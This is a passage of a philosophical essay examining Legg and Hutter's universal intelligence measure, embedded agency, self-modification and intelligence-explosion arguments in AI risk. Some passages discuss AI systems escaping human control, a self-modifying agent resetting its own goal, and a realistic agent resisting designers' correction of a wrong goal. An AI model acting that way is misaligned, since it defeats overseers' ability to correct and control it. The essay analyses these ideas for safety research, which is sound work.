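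| Strings at least this long | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 128 bits | 1/8 |
| 32,768 bits | 1/16 |
| 2³¹ bits (about 2 billion) | 1/32 |
| 2⁶³ bits (about 9 billion billion) | 1/64 |

A real reference machine can do more than quote, but it can run the quoting language with an interpreter of some fixed length. Any string can also be turned into an environment, such as a lock that rewards the agent for typing exactly that string. Let c be the number of bits needed for the interpreter and for turning the string into an environment. Nearly all locks with codes of 128 bits or more have a complexity above 100 bits, because there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of 100 bits or less. Environments with a complexity above 100 bits therefore have a combined weight of at least about 1/8 × 2^(−c). If we raise the cutoff from 100 bits to 2 billion, this lower bound falls only by a factor of four.

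On any reference machine, as the cutoff rises, the combined weight above it approaches zero more slowly than any computable sequence that approaches zero. This is because some enormous numbers, such as 10^(10^100), have very short descriptions, and the combined weight of all strings of such a length reflects the short description rather than the strings' length.

Alexander is right that some cutoff would do. The weights have a finite total, so for any margin there is a number of bits beyond which the remaining environments together cannot change a score by more than that margin. But no program can find a sufficient cutoff for every margin, and there is no particular reason to choose 100 bits. If c is 10, the environments above 100 bits have a total weight of at least about 1/8,192, which could easily decide which of two similar agents scores higher. If c is 100, the guaranteed minimum is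 negligible and the claim may well be true. But it can also be completely false, depending on the reference machine. Requiring every program on any reference machine to start with 101 extra zeros leaves the ranking of agents unchanged but gives every environment a complexity above 100 bits, so none of the score comes from environments at or below the cutoff.

Failing in every complex environment might therefore noticeably lower an agent's score, while failing only in ours barely lowers it. Even the combined weight of the complex environments has little to do with our world. Some of it belongs to locks whose codes no agent could guess, and some to simple games with a long irregular pattern in the background, which an agent plays well by ignoring the pattern.

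### Would a high scorer learn our world anyway?

Nobody is likely to build an agent that copies AIXI in every world but one. A defender of Υ can say that any realistic agent with a very high score must have good general methods for finding and using patterns, and that these methods would also work in the real world. Legg and Hutter argue similarly that an agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, and would be an "impressively powerful and flexible piece of technology".

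Their main support is the proof that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible wherever a general agent can achieve this. The result covers prediction problems, classification problems, and bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown odds. It also covers *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, and the agent can always get back to a situation it has left.

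This range is impressive, but convergence can take any amount of time. Suppose a lock has a 100-bit code, wrong guesses do no harm, and the agent earns a reward on every turn once the lock is open. An agent that tries a billion codes per second is certain to open it eventually, but may need 40 trillion years. A system trying to escape human control has to learn faster than people can respond. Some definitions of intelligence take such time limits into account. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes one by the computer scientist Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

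The words "wherever a general agent can achieve this" also exclude worlds with fatal mistakes. In one such world, an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a lifetime of reward and the other to none, with no clue beforehand and no way back. In another, the doors are swapped. Whichever door the agent picks, it does as badly as possible in one of the two worlds, so no agent can converge to the best performance in both. Our world contains many such choices. For example, an AI system that tries to escape and gets caught may not get a second attempt, because its operators can shut it down or retrain it.

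A system can avoid some fatal mistakes without making them first, because people have written a great deal about what is dangerous and why. This helps the defence, but the system would then succeed partly because of what it had read about this particular world, and Υ gives almost no credit for that knowledge.

The proof is also about AIXI, and the agent with the built-in defect shows that an agent can score close to AIXI without behaving like it. The defence therefore needs the empirical premise that the methods engineers actually use to build high-scoring agents also produce agents that learn well in the real world. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition of Υ.

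### Twenty people and a simple algorithm

One way to test whether these scores track real ability is to give the same test to people and to a program whose abilities we already know. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) did this in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, using a test based on Legg and Hutter's theory and related work. The program was Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that Legg and Veness also tested.

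The test takes place on a small board of cells. On each turn the player stays put or follows a link to another cell. Two other figures, Good and Evil, move around the board by repeating the same sequence of moves from different starting cells. Good leaves rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves penalties, on a scale from −1 to 1. The player sees the whole board but has to work out which figure is which and where they will go next. A player who moves at random earns zero on average.

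The human participants were 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each played seven boards, which ranged from three cells and 20 moves to nine cells and 80 moves, with 350 moves in total. The experimenters drew the cells as coloured squares and gave Good and Evil neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil. Q-learning played the same 20 sets of boards.

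Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people this doesn't prove that the two performed equally well. The published statistics are consistent with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a human deficit of about 0.09, which seems to rule out a large human advantage on these boards.

The comparison was not entirely even. Before the test, the experimenters had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept a good one. But the people could carry what they learned from one board to the next, while the program started afresh each time. The experimenters had also simplified the environments a good deal, for example by making Good and Evil never react to the player, so the results do not estimate anyone's Υ.

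Both people and Q-learning scored lower when Good and Evil's movements were more complex, as the theory predicts. The experimenters measured complexity by compressing the movements with a standard program and taking the length of the result. The correlation between complexity and score was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. A test can therefore match the theory in this respect and still not separate people from a simple algorithm.

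Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude that the scores misrepresent the real difference between it and people. They suspect that the weighting is responsible. A universal distribution makes very simple patterns highly probable, and they argue that this leaves no room for rich interaction, even in highly complex environments. They would give more weight to environments where knowledge builds up over time, where others react to what the player does and where social abilities matter. They doubt that larger boards and longer trials would have favoured people, because their players already found some of the patterns very difficult.

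Their conclusion assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Someone committed to Υ could deny this, consistent with Legg and Hutter's own doubts about the human score. But this reply would weaken the argument about AI risk. If people score about as high as Q-learning, a system could be well above the human level and still threaten no one, so the danger premise would lose its support. If the test is instead a poor measure of Υ, we still have no human score to compare with.

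### Weighting worlds by how likely they are

An obvious response is to keep the formula but give more weight to environments like ours. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed such a measure in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted it to better reflect the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are somewhat general but also somewhat specialized to particular environments and goals.

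Goertzel's *pragmatic general intelligence* uses one probability distribution over environments, ν, and another over goals, γ. An agent's score is its expected performance when ν picks the environment and γ picks the goal, over a period that suits the goal. If the two choices are independent, we can write this as

The score is Σ ν(μ) · γ(g) · V(π, μ, g), summed over all environments μ and goals g, where V is how well the agent with policy π achieves g in μ.

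Legg and Hutter make the goal part of the environment through the reward. Goertzel separates the two, so that we can ask how an agent would do with different goals in the same environment.

The earlier generalist had values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in environments A, B and C, and the specialist had 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. Suppose that C is by far the most like our world, so ν assigns probabilities of 0.1 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.8 to C, and that each environment comes with one goal. The generalist, which was far ahead under the simplicity weights, now scores 0.27 and the specialist 0.82. The new score is a better guide to success in our world, but it no longer favours the agent that does moderately well almost everywhere. Goertzel measures that quality separately as an agent's "degree of generality", which he uses to distinguish general from narrow AI.

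He also defines an "efficient" version, which divides performance by the computing effort each goal required. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) returns to both definitions and makes clear that a system scores higher on the efficient version if it uses fewer resources. This version is open to the objection that Schaul and colleagues raise against dividing reward by time.

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest a change closer to their original formula. They would replace K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program that produces the environment when the program can consult some background knowledge D without D counting toward its length. Their example of D is Wikipedia. Suppose an environment has a complexity of 1,000 bits, but D supplies all but 20 of them. Its weight rises from about 10^(−301) to about one in a million. An agent that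 is helpless there now loses enough of its score for a careful test to detect.

Wikipedia is an imperfect guide to which worlds are likely. It describes myths and film plots as well as chemistry and geography, so environments based on myths or films become simple too. So does an environment that rewards an agent for reciting the longest article. Similarly, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues warn that tests that depend heavily on knowledge may resemble the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the questions cover every subject but players need to learn very little during the game.

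### Is the result still universal?

Legg and Hutter's revised measure is technically as universal as the original. A program can ignore D, so no environment's complexity rises by more than a fixed number of bits, and every computable environment keeps some positive weight. But consulting D is in effect the same as using a reference machine with D built in, so the revised measure depends on D just as the original depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter describe the change as a way to "bias the test".

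Goertzel's measure is universal only if ν gives every computable environment a nonzero probability. Υ's simplicity weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are one such choice of ν. Schaul and colleagues point out that Υ can also be limited to a particular set of environments, such as tasks at which people excel, and they connect this with Goertzel's idea. They acknowledge that any restriction introduces a bias and makes the measure less general. But the simplicity weights aren't neutral either, because no weighting can treat infinitely many environments equally.

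*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) compares Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence with a later one by Goertzel, the ability "to achieve complex goals in complex environments", and concludes that they fundamentally agree. That is fair to the informal definition, which mentions only a wide range of environments. It fits Legg and Hutter's formula less well, because a single complex environment can barely change the score.

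Alexander offers a reason to count worlds that an agent will never encounter. He imagines a world-champion chess player trapped on the sinking *Titanic*, who will almost certainly never play again. He thinks the question of whether her chess skill is still relevant to her intelligence could go either way, but he chooses to treat it as relevant. That is a sensible way to use the word "intelligence". But the danger premise is more like a claim about who will get off the ship, and chess skill is poor evidence for that.

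Weights based on our world are clearly better for this purpose than weights based on simplicity, but weighting situations by their likelihood isn't quite right either. Almost everything an AI system does is routine. If only one in a million situations offers a chance to escape human control, a system that never takes one loses at most a millionth of its score, while a system that always escapes but handles everything else badly would score very low. We could give such situations more weight because so much depends on them, but the more we do this, the closer the score comes to measuring the power to escape control. That would make the danger premise true by definition and leave the growth premise without its usual evidence.

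## Can the measure describe a system that improves itself?

The growth premise allows that AI systems may come to exceed humans by improving themselves. A system would do this by rewriting its code or running it on better hardware. In Legg and Hutter's framework, though, an agent's code and hardware are not part of the world it acts on.

### An agent outside its world

In the formula for universal intelligence, Υ, an agent is just its policy, and Legg and Hutter put no limits on how it computes its actions. The agent can compute for any length of time without missing a turn, and nothing in the environment can damage or change the computation. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists three unrealistic assumptions in this framework: perfect memory, enormous computing resources and an inability to modify oneself.

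Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest Υ, to someone playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, but he doesn't think the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such a player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She can alter her brain, because it is made of the same stuff as everything else. A real AI system is an *embedded agent* like Emmy. It runs on physical chips, and anyone with access to its code, perhaps including the system itself, can change it.

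Υ's environments can imitate only part of Emmy's situation, because no environment can stop the agent itself or change how it thinks. An environment could contain a power cable and stop giving rewards once the agent cuts it, but the agent would go on choosing actions. An environment could also contain a fast computer, but the agent could only use it as a tool, like a pocket calculator.

### What goes up when a system improves?

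A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history, including those in which it has learned something. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) points out that Q-learning follows a single policy throughout its life, even though its response to a given situation changes as it learns. We can likewise describe a program that rewrites itself by a single policy that covers its behaviour before and after the rewrite. Each policy has only one Υ, so the program's score doesn't rise when it rewrites itself.

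Suppose an agent guesses each turn whether the left or right light will come on. A correct guess earns 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. The left light always comes on. The agent's old code guesses at random, and its new code always guesses left.

| Policy | Expected reward on turn 1 | Expected reward on later turns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
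| Old code on turn 1, then new code | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| New code throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A program that replaces its old code after turn 1 has a value of 0.75 both before and after the change. The change doesn't affect its value in any other environment either, so its Υ stays the same.

"It became more intelligent" therefore has to mean that one policy scores higher than another. The natural comparison is between the policy the program had at the start and the policy of its successor, which is the new code running from turn 1 in a fresh environment. On that comparison, the score rises from 0.75 to 1.0. If we instead start from the old code with self-rewriting switched off, it rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

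Under the natural comparison, a program gains less the sooner it improves itself. If it waits until after turn 10, its starting policy has a value of only about 0.5005, so its gain is almost 0.5. If it rewrites itself before turn 1, it gains nothing, because its starting policy already behaves exactly like its successor's. A system about to become superintelligent in an instant would therefore count as superintelligent already. That is defensible, since such a system would already be dangerous, but a test that ended before the rewrite would show nothing unusual.

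We also have to decide what the successor takes into the fresh environment. If it keeps everything it has learned, ordinary learning can raise the score as much as rewriting does. If it keeps only its code, we have to separate code from knowledge. That can't be done cleanly in neural networks, because the same numbers store what a network knows and determine how it processes new information.

The growth premise can still hold, because successive systems can be tested separately, as developers already do when they compare models. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) assumes a society of agents intelligent enough to construct a next generation of more intelligent agents. Each generation then has its own policy and its own score, and growth is a rising series of scores. I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines also fits this description.

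A high Υ doesn't guarantee that an agent can design a more intelligent one. An environment that rewards an agent for writing a more intelligent program is only one of infinitely many, and it has little weight in the measure unless its description is very short. The claim that more intelligent systems will build still more intelligent ones therefore needs separate evidence.

### What a self-modifying agent has to foresee

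Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving each action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other names the policy that will choose the next action. They distinguish three kinds of agent by how they evaluate a possible change:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal, but predicts it as if its present policy will go on making the decisions.
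- A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present goal, but takes into account that the new policy will be making the decisions.

Suppose that after turn 1 the light-guessing program can switch to always guessing left or always guessing right. A realistic agent calculates that left is worth 0.75 and right is worth 0.25, so it picks left. An ignorant agent values both at 0.5, so it might pick right and accidentally make itself worse. A hedonistic agent would instead change its goal to one that every outcome satisfies. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program doing this when it discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to reset its goal.

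"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that a hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a goal that is always fully satisfied, and that an ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. It also proves that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change to policies that serve its original goal equally well in the situations it actually reaches. That supports Häggström's account of the paperclip maximizer, which judges any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. But it also means an agent's goals are stable only if it evaluates changes in the right way, which depends on how its designers built it. If they gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct it.

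We can learn little about growth from the theorem about realistic agents. An agent that starts with an optimal policy cannot improve on it, and a rewrite that only saved computing time would not change the agent's value, because the model does not count that time. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which is much of what a real system would have to find out.

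### Measures for agents inside the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring offered what they called the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. They worried that an agent might take serious risks if it didn't realize that its computer or memory could be altered. They removed the separation between the agent and its environment in three steps.

1. They limit the agent's computing time and memory, and let it choose its next policy along with each action.
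2. They move its code and memory into the environment. The agent proposes its next version, but the environment determines what that version actually is.
3. They also have the environment do the agent's computing, so the agent gets only as much computing power as the world provides.

After step 2, no reward-seeking agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that checks each agent's code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

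After step 3, designers write an initial program, π₁, into the world, and the world does the rest. The program's value is the expected total of everything that follows:

**V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]**, where the sum runs over every possible πₜ.

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent into πₜ at step t, u is how good the history so far is, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The most intelligent agent is the initial program with the highest value among all programs up to some maximum length.

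Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a patch of cells, and u is 1 as long as a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good patch has to avoid them.

This measure counts a broken computer as a loss and better hardware as a possible gain, which Υ can't do. But the score still belongs to the initial program and covers everything that follows, so it doesn't rise when the agent improves itself. Comparing an agent with its successor also becomes harder. Orseau and Ring say the boundary between the agent and its world may quickly blur or disappear, and without a boundary it is unclear which part of the world is the successor.

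Almost everything also depends on ρ and u. On an otherwise empty Game of Life grid, a square of four live cells survives forever without doing anything. If u rewards its survival, the square gets the highest possible score. Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about ρ for our universe. Hibbard objects that their framework offers no way to calculate it, because it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter think the definition captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. That seems right, because we can use the formula to identify intelligent agents only after someone has supplied a model of the world and a standard of success.

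*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the agent as an algorithm that its environment runs. It assumes an environment that can simulate any algorithm and uses that environment as the reference machine for measuring complexity. This is an elegant way to choose a programming language, but we could apply it to our world only if we knew how our world computes.

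### Judging a successor from the inside

Υ compares policies across the same environments. An embedded agent can't compare its own options this way, because its choice is part of the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent wouldn't have taken the $10, and in logic an "if" claim counts as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable. With enough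 time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Self-improvement raises a similar problem of trust. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to build a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. But Löb's theorem prevents the agent from consistently trusting a reasoning system more powerful than itself. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a model by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in which an agent can put off an important task forever because it reasons incorrectly about future versions of itself.

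These are problems for an agent that reasons by proof. An outsider can still score the agent and its successor, and a system could test its successor before handing over control. But tests offer less assurance than proofs, particularly if the successor will face situations the tests didn't include.

Two papers from 2025 try to extend AIXI to embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter studied *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They proved that even when each observation copies the last action, a pattern a person would notice at once, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the pattern for some sequences of actions. A standard rescaling of its probabilities fixes this in environments without chance. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose those sequences itself.

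In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, replace the environment with a "universe" that contains the agent and the way it learns. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. They construct ideal agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe.

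An agent's predictions about itself can change what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

This is progress on how embedded agents could predict one another, but it doesn't settle how they would improve themselves. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how an earlier agent, reflective AIXI, treats recursive self-improvement, because it still has unlimited computing power. The same doubt seems to apply to Meulemans and colleagues' ideal agents, which rely on the same mathematical device.

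### Is intelligent software a mistake?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, rejects the idea of intelligent software. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. According to Bennett, AI researchers make a similar mistake when they treat software as a mind and hardware as its body, because software is only a state of the hardware. If f₁ is a program, f₂ the machine that interprets it and f₃ the world, the outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)). That outcome depends on f₂, so Bennett thinks no claim about the performance of f₁ alone can be objective. He cites Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI's rank depends on the reference machine.

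That finding gives Bennett less support than he suggests. The reference machine is part of the measure and need not be the computer that an agent runs on. Υ can also score a program and its machine together, because a policy can describe their combined behaviour, f₂(f₁). Bennett's criticism does apply to anyone who discusses a program's intelligence without saying what the program will run on.

In Bennett's alternative, the agent is part of the environment. A body or computer provides a finite vocabulary of statements about the world, and a task specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalize from few examples. Among the rules that fit the examples, the agent should pick the *weakest*, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open. Bennett argues that this rule is the most likely to work on new cases if all tasks are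 equally likely. An agent then reaches the upper bound on intelligence by using the weakest correct rule in the vocabulary that permits the weakest rules.

Giving all tasks equal weight is still a choice of weights, although Bennett defends it by arguing that the environment has no preferences among goals. He also concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed, because no physical system can have the unlimited vocabulary needed to reach the theoretical maximum. This doesn't follow, because human brains are finite physical systems too, and the danger premise only requires a system to be far above humans, which it could be without coming close to that maximum.

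### Comparing finished systems

The separation can still be a harmless idealization when we compare finished systems. A chess rating is useful even though it ignores the chance that a player will faint during a game. Similarly, we can run two AI systems as they are on reliable hardware and compare how they behave. If a system takes too long to answer, we can record a default action for that turn, as Orseau and Ring do in their first step. The growth premise needs only comparisons of this kind, between humans, present systems and later ones.

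It does more harm to the danger premise. Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous by protecting and extending the hardware it runs on. Such behaviour raises an agent's Υ only in environments that happen to imitate a shutdown by cutting off its rewards, or an upgrade by supplying a useful tool. A system with a very high Υ could therefore be much worse at protecting its own hardware than a system with a lower score.

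## Can intelligence explode on a bounded scale?

Universal intelligence, Υ, cannot exceed 1, and no agent scores higher than AIXI. Anyone who states the growth premise in terms of Υ therefore has to explain how intelligence could explode on a bounded scale. Hutter, who devised the measure with Legg, addressed this problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. The philosopher David Chalmers had avoided defining intelligence by arguing that many capacities correlated with it might explode, and intelligence along with them. Hutter mostly agreed but thought this left unclear what an explosion of intelligence would be.

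He defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to far beyond the human level, and an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time. A maximum score rules out the singularity. He writes that, at face value, it also makes an explosion impossible.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and a change of units

Hutter first imagines a world that contains only tic-tac-toe games. Programs easily learn a perfect strategy by playing against themselves, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Faster computers would then choose moves sooner, but the moves would be no better.

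Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. That takes far too much computation to be practical, so chess programs can get closer to perfect play but never reach it. Υ is similar in that no computer can run AIXI, though computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score.

Suppose the perfect chess program has an intelligence, I, of 1, and the best program available at time t has an intelligence of t. Intelligence then climbs steadily to 1 and stops. But someone could instead report 1/(1 − I), which ranks the programs in the same order but grows without limit as I approaches 1. A program at 0.9 would score 10, one at 0.99 would score 100, and one at 0.999 would score 1,000, although each would play the same moves as before.

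Whether that counts as an explosion depends on the kind of scale. An *ordinal scale* only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race. On an *interval scale*, differences are also meaningful. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as warming from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. We can say "twice as much" only on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero, as length does.

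The table shows three successive programs on Hutter's two scales and on a third that counts the nines in I.

| Program | I | 1/(1 − I) | Number of nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Second | 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| Third | 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 |

Progress slows in the second column, speeds up in the third and stays constant in the fourth. If intelligence has only an ordinal scale, all three columns describe the same history equally well, and there is no fact about whether growth was explosive.

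Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. He thinks an extra 0.001 makes a program only slightly more intelligent, and that a perfect program is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, but not infinitely more intelligent. He admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

However, the stretched scale can be more useful. If I is a system's chance of getting one step of a plan right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps up to and including its first mistake. A plan that needs all of its 100 independent steps to go right succeeds about 0.003% of the time when I is 0.9, 37% when I is 0.99 and 90% when I is 0.999.

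Υ does have a unit, expected reward. An extra 0.01 is the same amount of expected reward anywhere on the scale, and zero means no reward. But equal amounts of expected reward are not necessarily equal amounts of intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* notes that Υ is a variant of an earlier ordering of agents, and an ordering shows only which of two agents ranks higher. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* ranks agents without scoring them. One agent ranks above another if it earns more reward in a large enough group of environments, and a mathematical rule determines which groups are large enough. AI systems could overtake humans in such a ranking, but it couldn't show that they had done so by a wide margin.

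### How much room is there above us?

Hutter gives two reasons why an explosion might still be possible in practice. One is that a tiny difference in Υ could have enormous effects. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a very slightly higher score might determine which agents survive or gain power, as a split second can decide a winner-take-all race, though he calls this analogy weak.

A tiny difference in Υ can correspond to a large difference in ability, since an agent that fails completely in our world may lose less than 10⁻⁹⁰ of its score. For the same reason, the agent with the slightly higher score might be the one that fails here. A small lead in Υ helps in a contest only if it comes from abilities that the contest requires, and we can't tell from the total score whether it does.

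His other reason is that nobody knows where humans are on the scale. A rise toward the maximum could look like an explosion to anyone watching if we are near the bottom. But if we are near the top, machines with huge computing power but senses and means of action comparable to ours would be more intelligent than us and still comprehensible. Hutter takes seriously the possibility that we are near the top because behaviour that people once called irrational often turns out to be rational given the appropriate goal, so we may already be almost as good at achieving our goals as anything could be.

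Hutter doubts that intelligence reaches its limit near the human level, though he can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and neither difference is just a matter of speed. He knows of no good argument that the series should end near us. This extrapolation is reasonable, but it relies on our ordinary judgements about animals, not on measured scores.

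### Faster or more intelligent?

Some arguments for runaway growth are really about speed. Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's version of one such argument, which goes back to Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent infinite speed, but computers are so far from the physical limits that they could still become vastly faster.

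He asks what this would be like for a society of people whose minds run as software in a simulated world. If the computer speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow. If intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, the explosion would be of speed, not of intelligence, and the outsiders could understand the simulation by recording it and playing it back slowly.

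Speeding up only the agent is different, because it then has more time to think between observations. That should improve its decisions, although there may be a limit to how much extra thinking about the same information can help.

Υ doesn't measure speed directly. The agent and its environment take turns, so a person whose brain ran a thousand times faster would have the same Υ if she made the same choices. Yet in our world she could do nearly three years of thinking in a day. Extra speed raises Υ only if it leads to different actions, as when a chess program uses the time to search more deeply.

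The difference between speed and intelligence matters for both premises. Faster chips are not in themselves evidence that Υ will grow, so using them to support a growth premise about Υ is equivocation. A system might also become much harder to control just by becoming faster, even if its Υ stayed the same. Hutter doesn't claim that speed and intelligence are easy to separate, since many algorithms give better answers with more time. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing resources stay fixed, even with better algorithms.

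### Scales without a top

Other measures have no maximum. Hibbard proposed one in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) because he thought two features of Υ conflicted with how we judge people. Υ gives less weight to environments with long programs, which are usually harder, and it counts rewards from the first turn, before the agent has had time to learn.

His test is a guessing game between a predictor and an evader. On every turn, each player chooses 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins the turn if the choices match, and otherwise the evader wins. A predictor learns an evader if, after some turn, it never guesses wrong again.

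Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by how much computation they use. In the ordering he suggests, an evader at level 50 eventually uses fewer than 50 computing steps on every turn, and one at level 150 eventually uses fewer than 50n steps on turn n. Higher levels allow computation to grow even faster. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

For any level, there is a predictor that reaches it. On turn n, it runs each of the first n programs on a list of all programs for as many steps as the level allows. It then copies the output of the first program that has matched the evader so far. Each wrong program can cause only one mistake, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

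The scale has no maximum, but it still doesn't give "explosive growth" a meaning. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, point out that we can learn little from one extra point about how much harder the newly predictable evaders are. Going from level 50 to level 51 allows one more step per turn, while at some later level the limit on steps has to change from a multiple of n to a function that grows faster. So if a score doubled every year, we couldn't infer that anything else had doubled.

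They also suggest that ordinary numbers may be too limited to measure intelligence perfectly. Imagine an endless series of systems, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another system more intelligent than all of them. If every significant improvement adds at least one point, no ordinary number is high enough for that other system. Scores on Υ could keep rising through the series only in ever smaller steps, such as from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, so significant improvements would add less and less to the score. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* finds a related problem in one version of Legg and Hutter's measure, where certain agents all score 0 although some of them in a sense outperform others.

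Alexander and Hibbard try several replacements, including infinite numbers that come after all the whole numbers. These give the last system a place on the scale, but they make growth rates even harder to interpret. Doubling the first infinite number gives either a larger number or the same one, depending on the order of multiplication.

The guessing game is somewhat relevant to real capability, because a system trying to escape control would have to outguess people trying to outguess it. But its overseers would not use more computation on each successive turn. The important question would be how quickly the system learned to predict opponents of roughly fixed ability, but a predictor can make any finite number of mistakes and still reach a high level. A difference in growth rates can also take far too long to matter. A limit of n² steps grows faster than a limit of 10³⁰ × n steps, but overtakes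 it only after 10³⁰ turns. At a billion turns per second, that would take over 30 trillion years.

Hibbard's more realistic version limits evaders to a certain number of internal states and records how long the predictor takes to learn them all. His own method for this version tracks every possible evader, and with ten states there are more than 10²⁶ sets of rules an evader could follow. Alexander and Hibbard acknowledge that a system could be poor at this game and very intelligent in other ways, and that one could equally well measure it by its chess rating. They also prove that no program can always work out which of two predictors scores higher on Hibbard's original measure.

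### Is growth speeding up or slowing down?

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has adequately supported the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He distinguishes *relative* growth, which is the same from 1 to 2 as from 2 to 4, from *absolute* growth, which is the same from 1 to 2 as from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Many advocates of the singularity hypothesis expect growth to be faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

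Such a curve is impossible on Υ because no score can exceed 1. A machine also can't score a very large multiple of the human score unless humans score very low. Thorstad quotes two advocates whose minimum target is a machine at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. For a machine to score 100 times as high as humans on Υ, humans would have to score no more than 0.01, and even an agent that acts at random earns some reward.

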